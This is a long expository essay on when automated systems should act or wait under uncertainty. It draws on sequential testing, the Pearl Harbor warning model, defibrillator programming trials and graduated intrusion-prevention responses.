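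The parcel formula can include this. Suppose a dangerous parcel may go off before the second scan, leaving nothing to save, and the delay does no other harm. If the chance of this is 10%, then d is 9.5 and the threshold for immediate destruction is 0.81. At 50%, the threshold is 0.46. If the parcel is certain to go off before the scan, d is 95 and the threshold is back at 0.30. The two irreversibilities then offset each other completely, so waiting has no value and the machine should follow the ordinary cost rule.

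Two losses do not cancel out just because both are permanent. If five more seconds of monitoring hardly change the patient's risk of death, d is small and the defibrillator should wait. Trials of longer delays before a shock provide evidence about that risk. The objection is strongest when most of the damage would happen during the wait, which cannot be judged from the severity of the threat alone.

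The harm from delay may also change over time. A fire might do little damage in its first minute and ruin a building by the tenth. Waiting for one more reading can then be right several times in a row and wrong the next time, even if the probability of a fire has not changed. A fixed deadline is the extreme case, in which waiting does almost no harm until the deadline, but waiting any longer loses the whole benefit of acting.

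### When to stop gathering evidence

A responder that can take many readings needs a rule for when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald published one in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. After each reading, the responder adds the logarithm of that reading's likelihood ratio to a running total. If the total rises above an upper limit, it treats the threat as real. If the total falls below a lower limit, it treats the case as harmless. Between the limits, it takes another reading.

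Wald gave approximate formulas for the limits:

upper limit = (1 − miss rate) ÷ false alarm rate

lower limit = miss rate ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)

The miss rate is the share of real threats that the whole test dismisses. Suppose each scan has a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 30%, and the designers want both error rates for the whole test to be at most 1%. The limits on the likelihood ratio are then 99 and 1/99. Each alarm multiplies the ratio by 7/3 and each clear result divides it by 7/3, so the machine stops when one kind of result leads the other by six. This takes about 15 scans on average, while a test that uses a fixed number of scans and goes with the majority would need 31.

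The test saves readings by stopping early when the evidence is one-sided and continuing only when it is mixed. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer readings on average, whether the threat is real or not. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates this result, and *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (2025) gives a new proof for yes-or-no readings with equal error rates, like the scans above.

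Equal limits are appropriate when both kinds of mistake are equally serious. *Iterative Hypothesis Pruning and Distribution-based Early Labeling for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2025) uses the symmetric version and notes that it treats the two kinds of error as equivalent. When an action is irreversible, designers can raise the upper limit. If they allow one false alarm in a thousand and a miss rate of 5%, then with the same scanner, alarms must outnumber clear results by nine before the machine destroys a parcel, but clear results need to outnumber alarms by only four before it lets one through.

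The cost of delay also affects these limits. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that when a detector is watching for a change that may come at any time, a higher cost of delay leads to an earlier alarm. When each observation costs more, the best rule also stops sooner and continues observing over a narrower range of probabilities.

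Wald's test assumes that each reading is independent evidence, given the true state of the case. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) shows that without this assumption, a rule with two limits is generally no longer the best one. If a parcel's metal lining causes a false reading, it will cause the same error in the next eight scans, and the machine will reach its upper limit by counting one mistake nine times. Repetition protects against random noise but not against an error that all the readings share, so a second reading of a different kind may be worth more than many of the same kind. The test also has no maximum length, and a few cases will run far longer than average, which is a problem if the threat grows while the machine is still scanning.

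### Warning or waiting before Pearl Harbor

An intelligence analyst who sees signs of an attack has a similar choice. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) presents a model that compares the cost of an alert now with the cost of alerts at later dates. If a later date is better, the analyst waits for the next signal and repeats the calculation. The paper applies the model to the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941.

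The model tracks the possible locations of the Japanese aircraft carriers in 12-hour steps. American listening stations had stopped picking up signals from the carriers after November 26, and naval intelligence took the silence to mean that they were in home waters. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat the silence as evidence for an attack on Oahu, because carriers crossing the open Pacific to get there would also keep quiet. They initially put the probability that Oahu was the next target at about 10%, against 86% for Manila Bay in the Philippines. With each 12 hours of silence, the probability of Oahu rises slightly as that of Manila falls.

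In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, the best time to alert Oahu is December 2, five days before the attack. The probability of an attack within the next two days was then too small to show on the paper's graph. Even on December 6, the probability of an attack within a week was only 2.5%. The alert is worthwhile because they assume that a surprise attack on Oahu would do 100,000 times as much harm as an alert. Waiting until December 2 is best because the fleet needed only two days to respond, and an earlier alert would have done more harm without helping.

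The result depends heavily on those assumed costs. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no records from the period comparing the cost of an attack with that of sending the fleet to sea, so they based the figures on their "sense of history". They report that the recommendation is most sensitive to the assumed damage from an attack. On December 5, the model gives a half-percent probability of an attack within four days, which would not have justified an alert if the alert had cost 1% as much as the attack. They also knew where Japan had attacked. The Army's list of likely Japanese objectives did not include Hawaii, but they added Oahu because other reports warned that Japan might act "unpredictably".

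The example shows that an inexpensive and mostly reversible action requires little certainty. Ships sent to sea can return to port having lost only some fuel and training, so holding them back has almost no quasi-option value. The same probabilities would have been far too low to justify attacking the Japanese fleet first. The example does not show that a formula would have prevented the disaster. As Blum and Paté-Cornell point out, the model cannot correct a poor starting estimate, and after ten days of silence it still rated Manila a more likely target than Oahu.

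### Checking before approaching

*Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (Szczecina, 2026) tests the value of waiting in a simulation where checking carries a penalty. Fifty creatures were placed in a square field with 150 pieces of food and 20 stationary predators. They could not reliably tell food from predators, so each creature combined a sometimes incorrect label with a second, blurred signal to estimate how likely an object was to be food or a predator. Touching a predator killed a creature immediately, and running out of energy killed it slowly.

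Szczecina compared three policies. Blind creatures approached anything more likely to be food than a predator. Skeptical creatures approached or fled only when they were at least 65% confident, and otherwise stepped in a random direction. Verifying creatures used the same threshold, but below it they stood still and spent energy on a clearer look.

When at most one label in ten was wrong, creatures under all three policies survived for about 700 of the 750 time steps. As the labels got worse, blind creatures walked into predators, and their average survival fell to about 200 steps when half the labels were wrong. Verifying creatures lived longest at every level of noise. As noise increased, they starved more often than the others because each check took time and energy. But they still ate more on average, because avoiding predators let them live longer.

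The comparison between the skeptical and verifying creatures is more informative, since the blind policy ignores that one mistake is fatal and the other means a missed meal. In a harder version, predators were mislabelled as food more often than the reverse. At the highest noise level, skeptical creatures did about as badly as blind ones, while verifying creatures still did much better because they had extra information.

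The setting favours checking, however. The predators never move, so a creature that stops to look is in no danger from the predator it is looking at, and the second look is always more reliable than the first. In the parcel example's terms, d is a little lost energy and the second scan is good. The creatures also start by assuming that food and predators are equally common, although food is more than seven times as common, so they check more often than they need to, and some of the starvation may come from that error. If predators gave chase, each pause would be more dangerous and the case for running at the first sign of danger would be stronger.

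## Delay and gentler first steps in implanted defibrillators

Unlike the predators in that simulation, a dangerous heart rhythm can kill while an implanted defibrillator is still checking it. For many years doctors therefore set the devices to react within a few seconds and accepted that some shocks would be mistakes. Since 2008, trials have tested whether the devices can wait longer, ignore slower rhythms or try a milder treatment first.

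### How the device decides

Fleeman and Aleong (2019), in *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, describe the decision as a series of steps. First, the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, must beat faster than a programmed limit for a programmed time. This happens in ventricular fibrillation, when the ventricles quiver and pump almost no blood. It also happens in ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles and ranges from barely noticeable to fatal. But exercise can also push the heart rate over the limit, as can atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers that is usually not an emergency.

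The device then checks for signs that the fast rhythm is harmless. Ventricular tachycardia usually starts abruptly, while exercise raises the heart rate gradually. Ventricular tachycardia is also usually regular, unlike atrial fibrillation, and it changes the shape of each beat's electrical signal. One manufacturer's devices compare recent beats with a stored template of the patient's normal beat and withhold treatment if at least three of the last eight match. The standard setting requires a 70% match. A doctor can lower that figure to prevent more wrong shocks, but the device will then miss dangerous rhythms more often. At the highest heart rates, devices typically skip these checks, which is reasonable because a very fast rhythm is more likely to be lethal and leaves less time.

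If the rhythm still looks dangerous, the device acts without human approval. It can deliver a shock of about 800 volts for 5 to 10 milliseconds (Clementy, Bodin and colleagues, 2021, *The Defibrillation Conundrum*). It can also try pacing first, a short burst of weak pulses that may interrupt a tachycardia.

The device can identify a rhythm correctly and still treat it needlessly. Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*, call such treatments "unnecessary" because the tachycardia would have stopped by itself while the patient was still conscious. The Hospitalist reported that Maurizio Gasparini and colleagues found that 91% of fast ventricular tachycardias and 66% of ventricular fibrillation episodes ended within 30 beats. At the time, two large manufacturers still shipped devices that took only two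 or three seconds to detect fibrillation. Clementy and colleagues write that fibrillation rarely stops spontaneously, so many of the episodes that the devices counted as fibrillation were probably very fast tachycardias.

A tachycardia can end on its own even in the time a device takes to charge. *State of the art of ICD programming* reports that in PainFREE Rx II, a trial of pacing, 34% of fast tachycardias ended during the roughly 3.3 seconds of charging before a shock. If a device counts 30 beats before treating, which takes nine seconds at 200 beats a minute, the tachycardia often ends without treatment.

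### The harm from a wrong shock

Shocks are painful, and patients who receive many of them are more often anxious or depressed. Shocks can also stun the heart. Clementy and colleagues cite a Japanese study in which test shocks made already weak hearts pump less strongly. The effect was still present after five minutes but gone after four hours.

It is harder to tell whether shocks shorten lives. In MADIT II, an early trial of implanted defibrillators after heart attacks, patients who had received a wrong shock died at 2.3 times the rate of the others, and those who had received a correct shock died at 3.4 times the rate. Correct shocks can save lives, so much of this difference probably comes from the heart disease that made them necessary.

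Wrong shocks from faulty equipment allow a better comparison, because a broken wire can trigger a full shock in a patient whose heart is no worse than before. Fleeman and Aleong describe a study of 1,411 patients in which wrong shocks for atrial fibrillation were associated with higher mortality but wrong shocks from wire failures were not. Garnreiter (2017) reports in *Inappropriate ICD Shocks in Pediatric and Congenital Heart Disease Patients* that the ALTITUDE study found a similar pattern, with no higher mortality after shocks for electrical noise or for a fast but otherwise normal heartbeat. Clementy and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the research shows "undeniably" that shocks themselves do harm. They have good evidence of temporary injury, but the results for equipment failures suggest that the underlying disease accounts for most of the extra deaths.

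Wrong shocks used to be common. Fleeman and Aleong report that 13% to 17% of patients in the large early trials received them. Most studies of children and people born with heart defects found rates of 20% to 30%. Garnreiter attributes the higher rate partly to these patients' more active lives and naturally faster heartbeats.

### Trials of less aggressive settings

*Strategic programming of detection and therapy parameters in implantable cardioverter-defibrillators reduces shocks* (2008) reports the PREPARE study, which compared 700 patients whose devices had new settings with 689 patients from two earlier trials. The new settings required 30 of 40 beats to reach a rate of at least 182 a minute, added checks for harmless rhythms and used pacing before shocks. In the first year, 9% of patients with the new settings received a shock, compared with 17% of the earlier patients. Fainting was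 about equally common in both groups. Because the comparison patients came from earlier trials and several settings changed at once, PREPARE cannot show how much of the improvement came from waiting.

MADIT-RIT, a randomised trial that Arthur Moss presented in 2012, enrolled 1,500 patients who had a high risk of a lethal rhythm but had not yet had one. According to Garnreiter, the trial's three defibrillator settings differed in how long a fast rhythm had to last before the device treated it.

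| Heart rate (beats a minute) | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 to 199 | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| 200 to 249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026), in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions*, summarise the results as hazard ratios, which divide the rate of an event in one group by its rate in another. Compared with conventional settings, the hazard ratio for a first wrong treatment, whether pacing or a shock, was 0.21 with the high-rate settings and 0.24 with the delayed ones. For death from any cause, it was 0.45 with the high-rate settings, so patients in that group died at less than half the conventional rate. Deaths also fell by about 45% in the delayed group, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance in the original paper.

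The clearest fall in deaths therefore came in the high-rate group, whose devices waited only 1.5 seconds longer than the conventional ones at 200 beats a minute and above. The main difference was that the high-rate devices ignored every slower rhythm. This supports a higher heart-rate threshold, while the evidence for waiting comes from the delayed group.

ADVANCE III tested waiting more directly. Gasparini, Proclemer and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of long-detection interval vs standard-detection interval for implantable cardioverter-defibrillators*, randomly assigned 1,902 patients to treatment after 18 of 24 fast beats or after 30 of 40. At 200 beats a minute, the longer setting delays treatment by about 3.6 seconds. Over a median of 12 months, it reduced treatments from 67 to 42 per 100 patient-years and first wrong shocks from 11.6 to 5.1. Total shocks fell from 30 to 19, but the difference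 was not quite statistically significant. The hazard ratio for death was 0.87, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Doctors were slow to apply these results to patients who already had a device. In *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, Martini, Kalscheur and colleagues (2022) cite a registry in which doctors reprogrammed 64% of older devices within 20 months of MADIT-RIT's publication, but only 2% got the high-rate or delayed settings. Newer devices wait longer before treating, but Noordman and colleagues note that with typical settings most treatments still begin within 10 seconds.

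### Why fewer patients died

The usual explanation for MADIT-RIT's fall in deaths is that the new settings prevented harmful treatments. *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* (Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, 2014) examined the 71 deaths that occurred over an average of 1.4 years. Patients who had received a correct shock died at 6.3 times the rate of the others, and patients who had received a wrong treatment died at 2.6 times the rate. The ratio for correct pacing alone was 1.02, but with so few deaths the true figure could lie between 0.36 and 2.88.

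Adjusting for the treatments each patient received hardly changed the gap in deaths between the groups. The adjustment should have removed most of the gap if harmful treatments explained the extra deaths. Patients with conventional settings died at about 2.2 times the rate of patients with high-rate settings before the adjustment and 2.0 times after it. The treatments may have done damage that the model missed, but chance could also explain much of the gap, since the adjusted ratio could be as low as 1.06 and about a third of the deaths were unrelated to the heart. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial* (2012) describes the trial's findings as "hypothesis generating".

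The American College of Cardiology's *Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients* (2014) suggests that ADVANCE III may have found no clear reduction in deaths because its delay was a different length. This explanation fits MADIT-RIT poorly, because the high-rate group did best in that trial without a long delay. The College's *ADVANCEIII Trial Shows Better Outcomes With Long Detection Programming* (2017) reports that longer detection seemed to reduce deaths among 545 ADVANCE III patients with single-chamber devices. But the trial as a whole found little difference, so the remaining patients cannot have benefited much, and small subgroups often differ by chance.

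Garnreiter cites two pooled analyses in which more lenient settings reduced both deaths and wrong shocks. The lenient settings are therefore unlikely to cause many deaths in patients like those in the trials, but the estimate that they halve deaths is probably too high.

### Who loses from waiting

Doctors originally feared that patients would faint before the device acted. MADIT-RIT found no increase in fainting. In ADVANCE III, however, fainting from abnormal rhythms was more common with the longer wait (3.1 vs 1.9 cases per 100 patient-years). The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a quarter fewer faints to more than three times as many. Fleeman and Aleong, and De Sensi and colleagues, both report this as no increase, which is more than the trial can establish. In Martini and colleagues' study, none of the 193 patients with the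 newer settings fainted, compared with 2.8% of 254 earlier patients. Most were male veterans at one centre, and the comparison was not randomised.

Noordman and colleagues acknowledge that some patients might benefit from early treatment, because fainting can injure them and undermine their trust in their own bodies. Fainting is most dangerous for someone who is driving or standing on a ladder.

A higher rate limit harms different people, those who cannot tolerate a relatively slow tachycardia. A device set to act only at 200 beats a minute or above will not treat a slower rhythm, however long it lasts. Clementy and colleagues describe a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices acted only above 220. About 1.9% had symptoms from untreated rhythms between 170 and 220, and the investigators attributed no deaths to the setting. For Brugada syndrome, a rhythm disorder, Garnreiter cites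 an estimate that a limit of 222 would prevent 70% of wrong shocks but might also prevent correct ones in 1.7% of patients.

Bruce Wilkoff, first author of the PREPARE study, accepted this tradeoff in an editorial that Stuart quotes in *AHA*. Wilkoff advised doctors to wait for certainty, expecting "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias" but better survival overall.

Most of the evidence concerns people who have never had a lethal rhythm. PREPARE and MADIT-RIT enrolled only such patients, and such patients made up three quarters of those in ADVANCE III. Dangerous rhythms are more common in people who have already survived a cardiac arrest. The same reading is therefore more likely to be a real emergency, so settings that suit the first group may be too cautious for the second.

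### Pacing before a shock

Pacing before a shock is a simple graduated response. A burst of pulses slightly faster than the tachycardia can break the loop of electrical activity that sustains it, without the pain of a shock. Many devices can pace while charging for a shock, so trying pacing first need not delay the shock.

In PainFREE Rx II, pacing appeared to end about 72% of fast tachycardias, but the devices started treatment early, so some of those rhythms would have stopped anyway. *Different impact of long-detection interval and anti-tachycardia pacing in reducing unnecessary shocks* (Arenal, Proclemer and colleagues, 2016) used the ADVANCE III data to separate the effects of waiting and pacing. Devices with the shorter wait paced 208 episodes of fast ventricular tachycardia and ended 63% of them. Devices with the longer wait paced 138 episodes and ended 52%, leaving 66 that needed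 a shock.

Arenal and colleagues concluded that waiting and pacing together prevent about two thirds of shocks. They counted every paced episode as one that would have led to a shock without pacing. Some would not have, since a third of the fast tachycardias in PainFREE Rx II ended while the device was charging.

Pacing may also work less well after a long wait. Some newer devices can pace after as few as 12 of 16 fast beats, according to *Early is on time*. But the successes counted for early pacing include rhythms that would have stopped on their own within a few more beats, so a higher success rate would not prove that it works better.

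A randomised trial avoids this problem by counting the shocks that patients receive. *Assessment of Antitachycardia Pacing in Primary Prevention Patients* (Schuger, Joung and colleagues, 2024) reports the APPRAISE ATP trial, which assigned 2,595 patients to devices that tried one burst of pacing before a shock or to devices that only shocked. All the devices used modern, slower detection. Over an average of 38 months, 129 patients in the pacing group received a shock, compared with 178 in the shock-only group (hazard ratio 0.72). About one patient in 26 avoided a first shock because of pacing.

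The other results were less favourable to pacing. Total shocks hardly differed, at 12.3 per 100 patient-years with pacing and 14.9 without. The American College of Cardiology's *Assessment of Primary Prevention Patients Receiving an ICD* (2024) adds that pacing ended 54% of tachycardias but accelerated 3.7%. Arrhythmia storms, in which several dangerous episodes occur close together, were more than twice as common with pacing, at 5.3 per 100 patients against 2.3. One storm can involve many shocks, which may be why fewer patients received a shock but the total barely fell. The hazard ratio for death was 1.15, with a range of 0.94 to 1.41, so pacing could slightly reduce the risk of death or substantially increase it.

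Pacing can worsen the danger it is meant to stop, whereas the parcel store could only fail to contain one. In about one episode in 27, pacing made the rhythm faster. *Arrhythmogenicity of anti-tachycardia pacing in patients with implantable cardioverter defibrillator* reports that older trials of various pacing methods found acceleration in 3.7% to 21% of cases. This risk matters more in a first step than in a last resort because the device takes the first step much more often.

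The result also matters when choosing which device to implant, because a defibrillator that lies entirely under the skin cannot pace in this way, while a newer type with its wire outside the heart and blood vessels can. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* reports that pacing by these newer devices ended 60 of 87 tachycardias in a registry. The registry had no comparison group, so some of those tachycardias might have stopped without treatment.

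### Letting the patient stop the shock

Some patients wear a defibrillator for weeks or months while doctors decide whether they need an implant. The device warns the patient before it shocks, and the patient can cancel the shock by pressing two buttons at the same time. A patient who has fainted can't press them and will receive the shock. A press also indicates that enough blood is reaching the brain to keep the patient awake, which the device can't determine from heart rate alone.

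De Sensi and colleagues report how 781 patients in a European registry used the buttons. Ten patients received correct shocks for 13 episodes, and another 22 cancelled 47 treatments. Recordings showed that 24 of the cancelled treatments were for sustained ventricular tachycardias and 23 were for fast rhythms from the upper chambers. About half the cancellations therefore stopped shocks that doctors would normally count as correct. The patients were well enough to refuse those shocks, though nobody can know how the episodes would have ended with them.

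Wearers can also take the device off, which prevents it from delivering a shock until they put it back on. In VEST, a randomised trial of the wearable defibrillator after heart attacks, 48 patients assigned the device died, and only 12 of them were wearing it at the time of the fatal event. Sicker patients may have taken it off in hospital, so these figures do not show how many of the other 36 it would have saved.

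Implanted devices have no such button, but Noordman and colleagues propose adding one through a phone or smartwatch. Before pacing or shocking, the device would sound an alarm on the phone and go ahead unless the patient pressed a button. Pressing it would delay treatment only briefly, giving the patient time to stop a car or climb down from a ladder. The alarm might repeat every ten seconds for the first minute, every minute for the next nine and every five minutes for the following hour, with shorter intervals for faster tachycardias. Above a set heart rate, the device could treat the patient even if they pressed the button. A smartwatch could also reduce the number of alarms by estimating whether blood pressure was adequate.

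The proposal is still hypothetical, and Noordman and colleagues list its dangers. The alarm could distract a driver or frighten an anxious patient, a bystander could press the button during a real emergency, and criminals could hack the phone. They want a randomised trial first, beginning with relatively healthy patients. They also argue that a patient who does not press the button would be no worse off than today. That is true only if the countdown fits into the time the device already spends detecting the rhythm and charging. Otherwise, every unconscious patient would wait longer for a shock without being able to use the veto.

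### How much a correct shock achieves

The right setting also depends on how much good a correct shock does, which is L in the cost rule. De Sensi and colleagues reject doctors' common practice of counting each correct shock as a life saved, partly because many tachycardias stop by themselves and partly because a patient can die soon after a successful shock. In VEST, 20 of the 1,524 patients assigned the wearable device received a correct shock. Every shock restored a normal rhythm at first, but six of the 20 patients died within 90 days.

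In two trials, implanting a defibrillator soon after a heart attack made almost no difference to total deaths. In the first, with 674 patients, 12 people with a defibrillator died of abnormal rhythms, against 29 without one, but total deaths were almost the same in both groups. In the second, with 898 patients, 116 people died with the device and 117 without it. De Sensi and colleagues caution that doctors cannot always determine the cause of such deaths. They attribute the similar totals to the fact that the patients most at risk of a lethal rhythm are often also dying of heart failure or another heart attack, which a shock cannot prevent.

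This does not justify withholding a shock from someone in ventricular fibrillation, who will almost certainly die without one. Fourteen of the 20 patients in VEST were still alive after 90 days. The lower value of L matters more for a tachycardia that the patient can tolerate. A shock may then prevent little harm, so the device should require stronger evidence before delivering one.

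## Graduated response in intrusion prevention

Graduated response requires stronger evidence for each harsher step. Network security is a good place to test it because a security system may have a dozen responses, from writing a line in a log to erasing a computer's disk, whereas a defibrillator can only pace or shock. Most of the security responses are also easier to undo than a shock.

### From reporting to blocking

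NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), which replaced its 2001 guide *Intrusion Detection Systems (IDS)*, distinguishes two kinds of system. A detection system monitors a computer or network for signs of attack and reports them. A prevention system does the same but can also try to stop the attack. Administrators can usually turn a prevention system into a detection system by switching off the blocking, since the two differ only in the responder. The guide's account of products is dated, as NIST never finalised the draft revision it released in 2012, but the responses it lists are still familiar.

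A system that only reports can work from a copy of the network's traffic, but one that has to block reliably must sit in the traffic's path. A system working from a copy can try to end a connection by sending each side a message that seems to come from the other, but Scarfone and Mell note that this message often arrives too late.

They also report that many organisations tune their detectors to miss fewer attacks and accept more false alarms, which staff then sort through. This is reasonable while only staff act on the alarms. If an administrator turns on blocking without changing the cut-off, the same false alarms interrupt legitimate work. Most products let administrators choose a response for each type of alert, so they can turn on blocking for precise alerts and keep imprecise ones as reports only.

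### The response ladder

The table lists common responses in rough order of severity.

| Step | What a false alarm costs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | A little storage | Ignore or delete the entry |
| Alert an analyst | Minutes of attention | Close the alert |
| Slow the connection | Legitimate transfers take longer | Lift the limit |
| Block an address for a set time | Users cannot reach the service, and a sale may be lost | Let the block expire or remove it early |
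| Isolate a machine from the network | Its user stops working, and any service it runs goes down | Reconnect it |
| Disable an account | Its owner loses access to everything the account opens | Re-enable the account |
| Wipe a machine | Recent files and evidence disappear, and rebuilding takes hours | Reinstall it and restore a backup, if one exists |

The order depends on the target. Isolating a receptionist's laptop does less harm than slowing a hospital's main database.

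An action's severity also doesn't always indicate whether it can be reversed. *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a practitioner's guide to setting limits on AI agents, counts an action as a deletion if the agent could not put everything back in the same system without a saved copy. Isolating a machine is disruptive but does not count as a deletion. Killing a suspicious program does, because it erases whatever was in the program's memory, which may have been the only evidence of what an intruder did. Quarantining a suspicious file also counts, because staff can restore the file only from a stored copy, which the security product deletes after a set number of days.

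As with the parcel machine, the threshold for each step depends on how that step compares with the next-best option. Once a machine is isolated, it can do little further harm to the network, so wiping it immediately would prevent little extra damage and would destroy the evidence it holds. The threshold for an automatic wipe should therefore be very high.

### Benefit and regret

Organisations often hesitate to automate responses because a wrong one could disrupt their work. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) suggests sorting actions by their benefit against a threat and by the regret they would cause if they disrupted the organisation. Benefit is low when nobody has confirmed the threat or knows how serious it is.

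High-benefit, low-regret actions are well-documented responses to well-understood threats, such as removing malware or locking an account after repeated failed logins. The Laboratory notes that organisations have let security products take such actions automatically for almost two decades, often without knowing the products' decision logic.

Low-benefit, low-regret actions respond to unconfirmed threats but are unlikely to break anything. One example is blocking a suspicious address that nobody in the organisation has ever tried to contact. The Laboratory considers this quadrant the best place to add automation.

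High-benefit, high-regret actions include installing an urgent software patch and dealing with a compromised website that is essential to the organisation. People should oversee these actions, and how much they automate depends on the organisation's risk tolerance. The Laboratory would prefer to prevent such emergencies rather than respond to them.

When the benefit is low and the regret is high, it advises against automation. Staff should investigate until they know enough to move the case to another quadrant. To do this, they need to know what normal activity on their network looks like.

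The claim that machines can act on unconfirmed threats follows from the cost rule, because the threshold for acting approaches zero as the harm from a needless action does. The example of the unused address also shows how an organisation can learn that an action would do little harm without learning more about the threat, by checking its own records to see whether anyone would miss the address.

But small harms add up when a responder acts often. The security device from the first section raised about a million false alarms and 990 true ones over a billion events. If each wrongful block wasted one minute, the total would be about 16,700 hours, or 17 hours for each attack the device stopped. That may still be worthwhile, but a manager who considered only one block at a time would not see the total.

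### Choosing a response by cost

The matrix has only two levels for each quantity. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues instead assign each type of attack a numerical damage cost and response cost, including the following.

| Attack | Damage cost | Response cost |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of a machine from outside | 100 | 60 |
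| Guessing a password | 50 | 20 |
| Crashing a service | 30 | 10 |
| Scanning quickly for weaknesses | 2 | 5 |

The system multiplies both the damage cost and the response cost by the importance of the target, from 1 for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall. It responds only if the damage cost exceeds the response cost, and otherwise writes a log entry. It therefore logs scans and acts on everything else.

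Lee and colleagues tested the cost rule on data from a simulated military network. Ignoring every attack would have cost 38,256 units, and perfect detection with the best responses would have cost 24,046. Systems that responded to every intrusion they detected cost between 27,105 and 28,255. Adding the rule cut this by about 9%, to between 24,646 and 25,776.

All of the saving came from not responding to scans, the only attacks in the scheme that cost more to answer than to ignore. Lee and colleagues suggest deciding first which attacks deserve no response and then choosing cost figures to match. The experiment shows that a system can apply such a policy, but it can't test whether the policy is right.

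Their rule also ignores the chance that an alarm is false. They suggest that wrongly cutting off a legitimate user costs as much as an attack that takes down the service, which is 30 on their scale. For an alarm that reports an outside takeover, responding is then worthwhile only if

100p > 60 + 30(1 − p)

or when the probability of a real attack exceeds about 0.69. Their rule would respond at any probability, since 100 is more than 60. This probably mattered little in the test, where the detectors misclassified fewer than 0.2% of connections. At the 2% precision in Axelsson's worst scenario, 49 out of 50 responses would be mistakes.

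They also apply graduation to the detector. It first tries to classify each connection using the measurements that need the least computation, and computes more demanding ones only if those are inconclusive. This cut computation by 57% to 79% with little effect on the costs of attacks and responses.

Giving each response a single penalty score leaves out its side effects. Shutting down a database also stops every website that relies on it. Thomas Toth and Christopher Kruegel addressed this with a method that models the network, estimates how each response would affect the network's services, and picks the response with the smallest penalty. Natalia Stakhanova and colleagues later weighted the expected damage by the system's confidence that an attack was under way, which lets a responder act before the attack is complete.

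In *ADEPTS*, Foo, Wu and colleagues combine several of these factors to protect an online bookshop connected to a warehouse and a bank. Their system uses a graph of the goals an intruder might reach. For example, an intruder may need to take over the web server before reaching the database. When alarms arrive, ADEPTS estimates which goals the intruder has probably reached and where the attack could spread next. It then chooses responses according to how much they would disrupt legitimate use, how well they have worked before, and how likely the intrusion is to be real. The system might stop new orders, for instance, but still let customers browse the catalogue.

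An administrator chooses how to weigh false alarms against missed attacks by setting ADEPTS to an aggressive, moderate or conservative policy. The aggressive policy accepts the most false alarms for each missed attack. ADEPTS also learns from its results, which creates the same difficulty as judging early pacing in defibrillators. Some attacks fail by themselves, and a responder that counts these as its successes will overestimate how well its actions work.

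All these methods need cost estimates, which can be very uncertain. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) points out that one industry report's figures for ordinary breaches and "mega" breaches differ by a factor of about a hundred. Raising the estimated benefit of a response by that factor would lower a threshold of 10% to about 0.1%.

*Survivor* (2019), a system that helps infected computers recover, avoids false precision by rating costs in words such as "low" and "high". These ratings are enough to choose the least disruptive of several responses, but not to set how confident the system must be before it uses any of them. Costs can also change with the situation. Restarting a car component may be harmless when the car is parked and dangerous on a motorway. *REACT* (2024), which designs a responder for cars, distinguishes fixed costs from costs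 that the system recalculates from live data.

### When to take each step

In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2021) fix the order of the responses and study when to take each one. Every 30 seconds, their defender counts severe alerts, milder alerts and login attempts, and updates the probability that an intruder is inside. It then waits or takes the next of up to three actions. The first cancels users' login certificates, which recovers any accounts the intruder has taken over. The next blocks addresses that the detector has flagged, and the last closes the gateway to all outside traffic. The defender earns points for keeping the service running and for acting during a real intrusion, and loses points for every time step an intruder remains active.

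Hammar and Stadler prove that the best policy gives each action its own probability threshold, and that each threshold is at least as high as the one before. The proof assumes that high alert counts are relatively more common during an intrusion. This ordering makes sense because a needless early action interrupts service for only one step, while needlessly closing the gateway ends it for good. In practice, staff could reopen the gateway, which would lower the final threshold.

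Calculating the best thresholds exactly would take too long, so their algorithm, called T-SPSA, finds good ones by trial and error:

1. Start with a random threshold for each action.
2. Toss a coin for each threshold to decide whether to move it slightly up or down. Make a second set with every move reversed.
3. Simulate one attack with each set and compare the defender's scores.
4. Use the difference between the scores to estimate how changing each threshold would affect the result.
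5. Move all the thresholds a small distance in the direction that seems better, then repeat with smaller moves.

Each round needs only two simulated attacks, however many thresholds there are. The algorithm can converge on thresholds that are better than any nearby but not the best overall, so Hammar and Stadler ran it several times from different starting points.

They also tested the learned thresholds on a working copy of a network with 31 components, using real attack tools. These thresholds stopped nearly every intrusion and seldom triggered a response before one had begun. They did much better than responding to every alert and better than Snort, a widely used intrusion prevention system. In simulation, they beat a standard method that uses one threshold for all the actions. Results were worse against the two more skilled attackers, whose activity produced alert counts much like those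 of normal traffic, and the defender was more likely to act too early.

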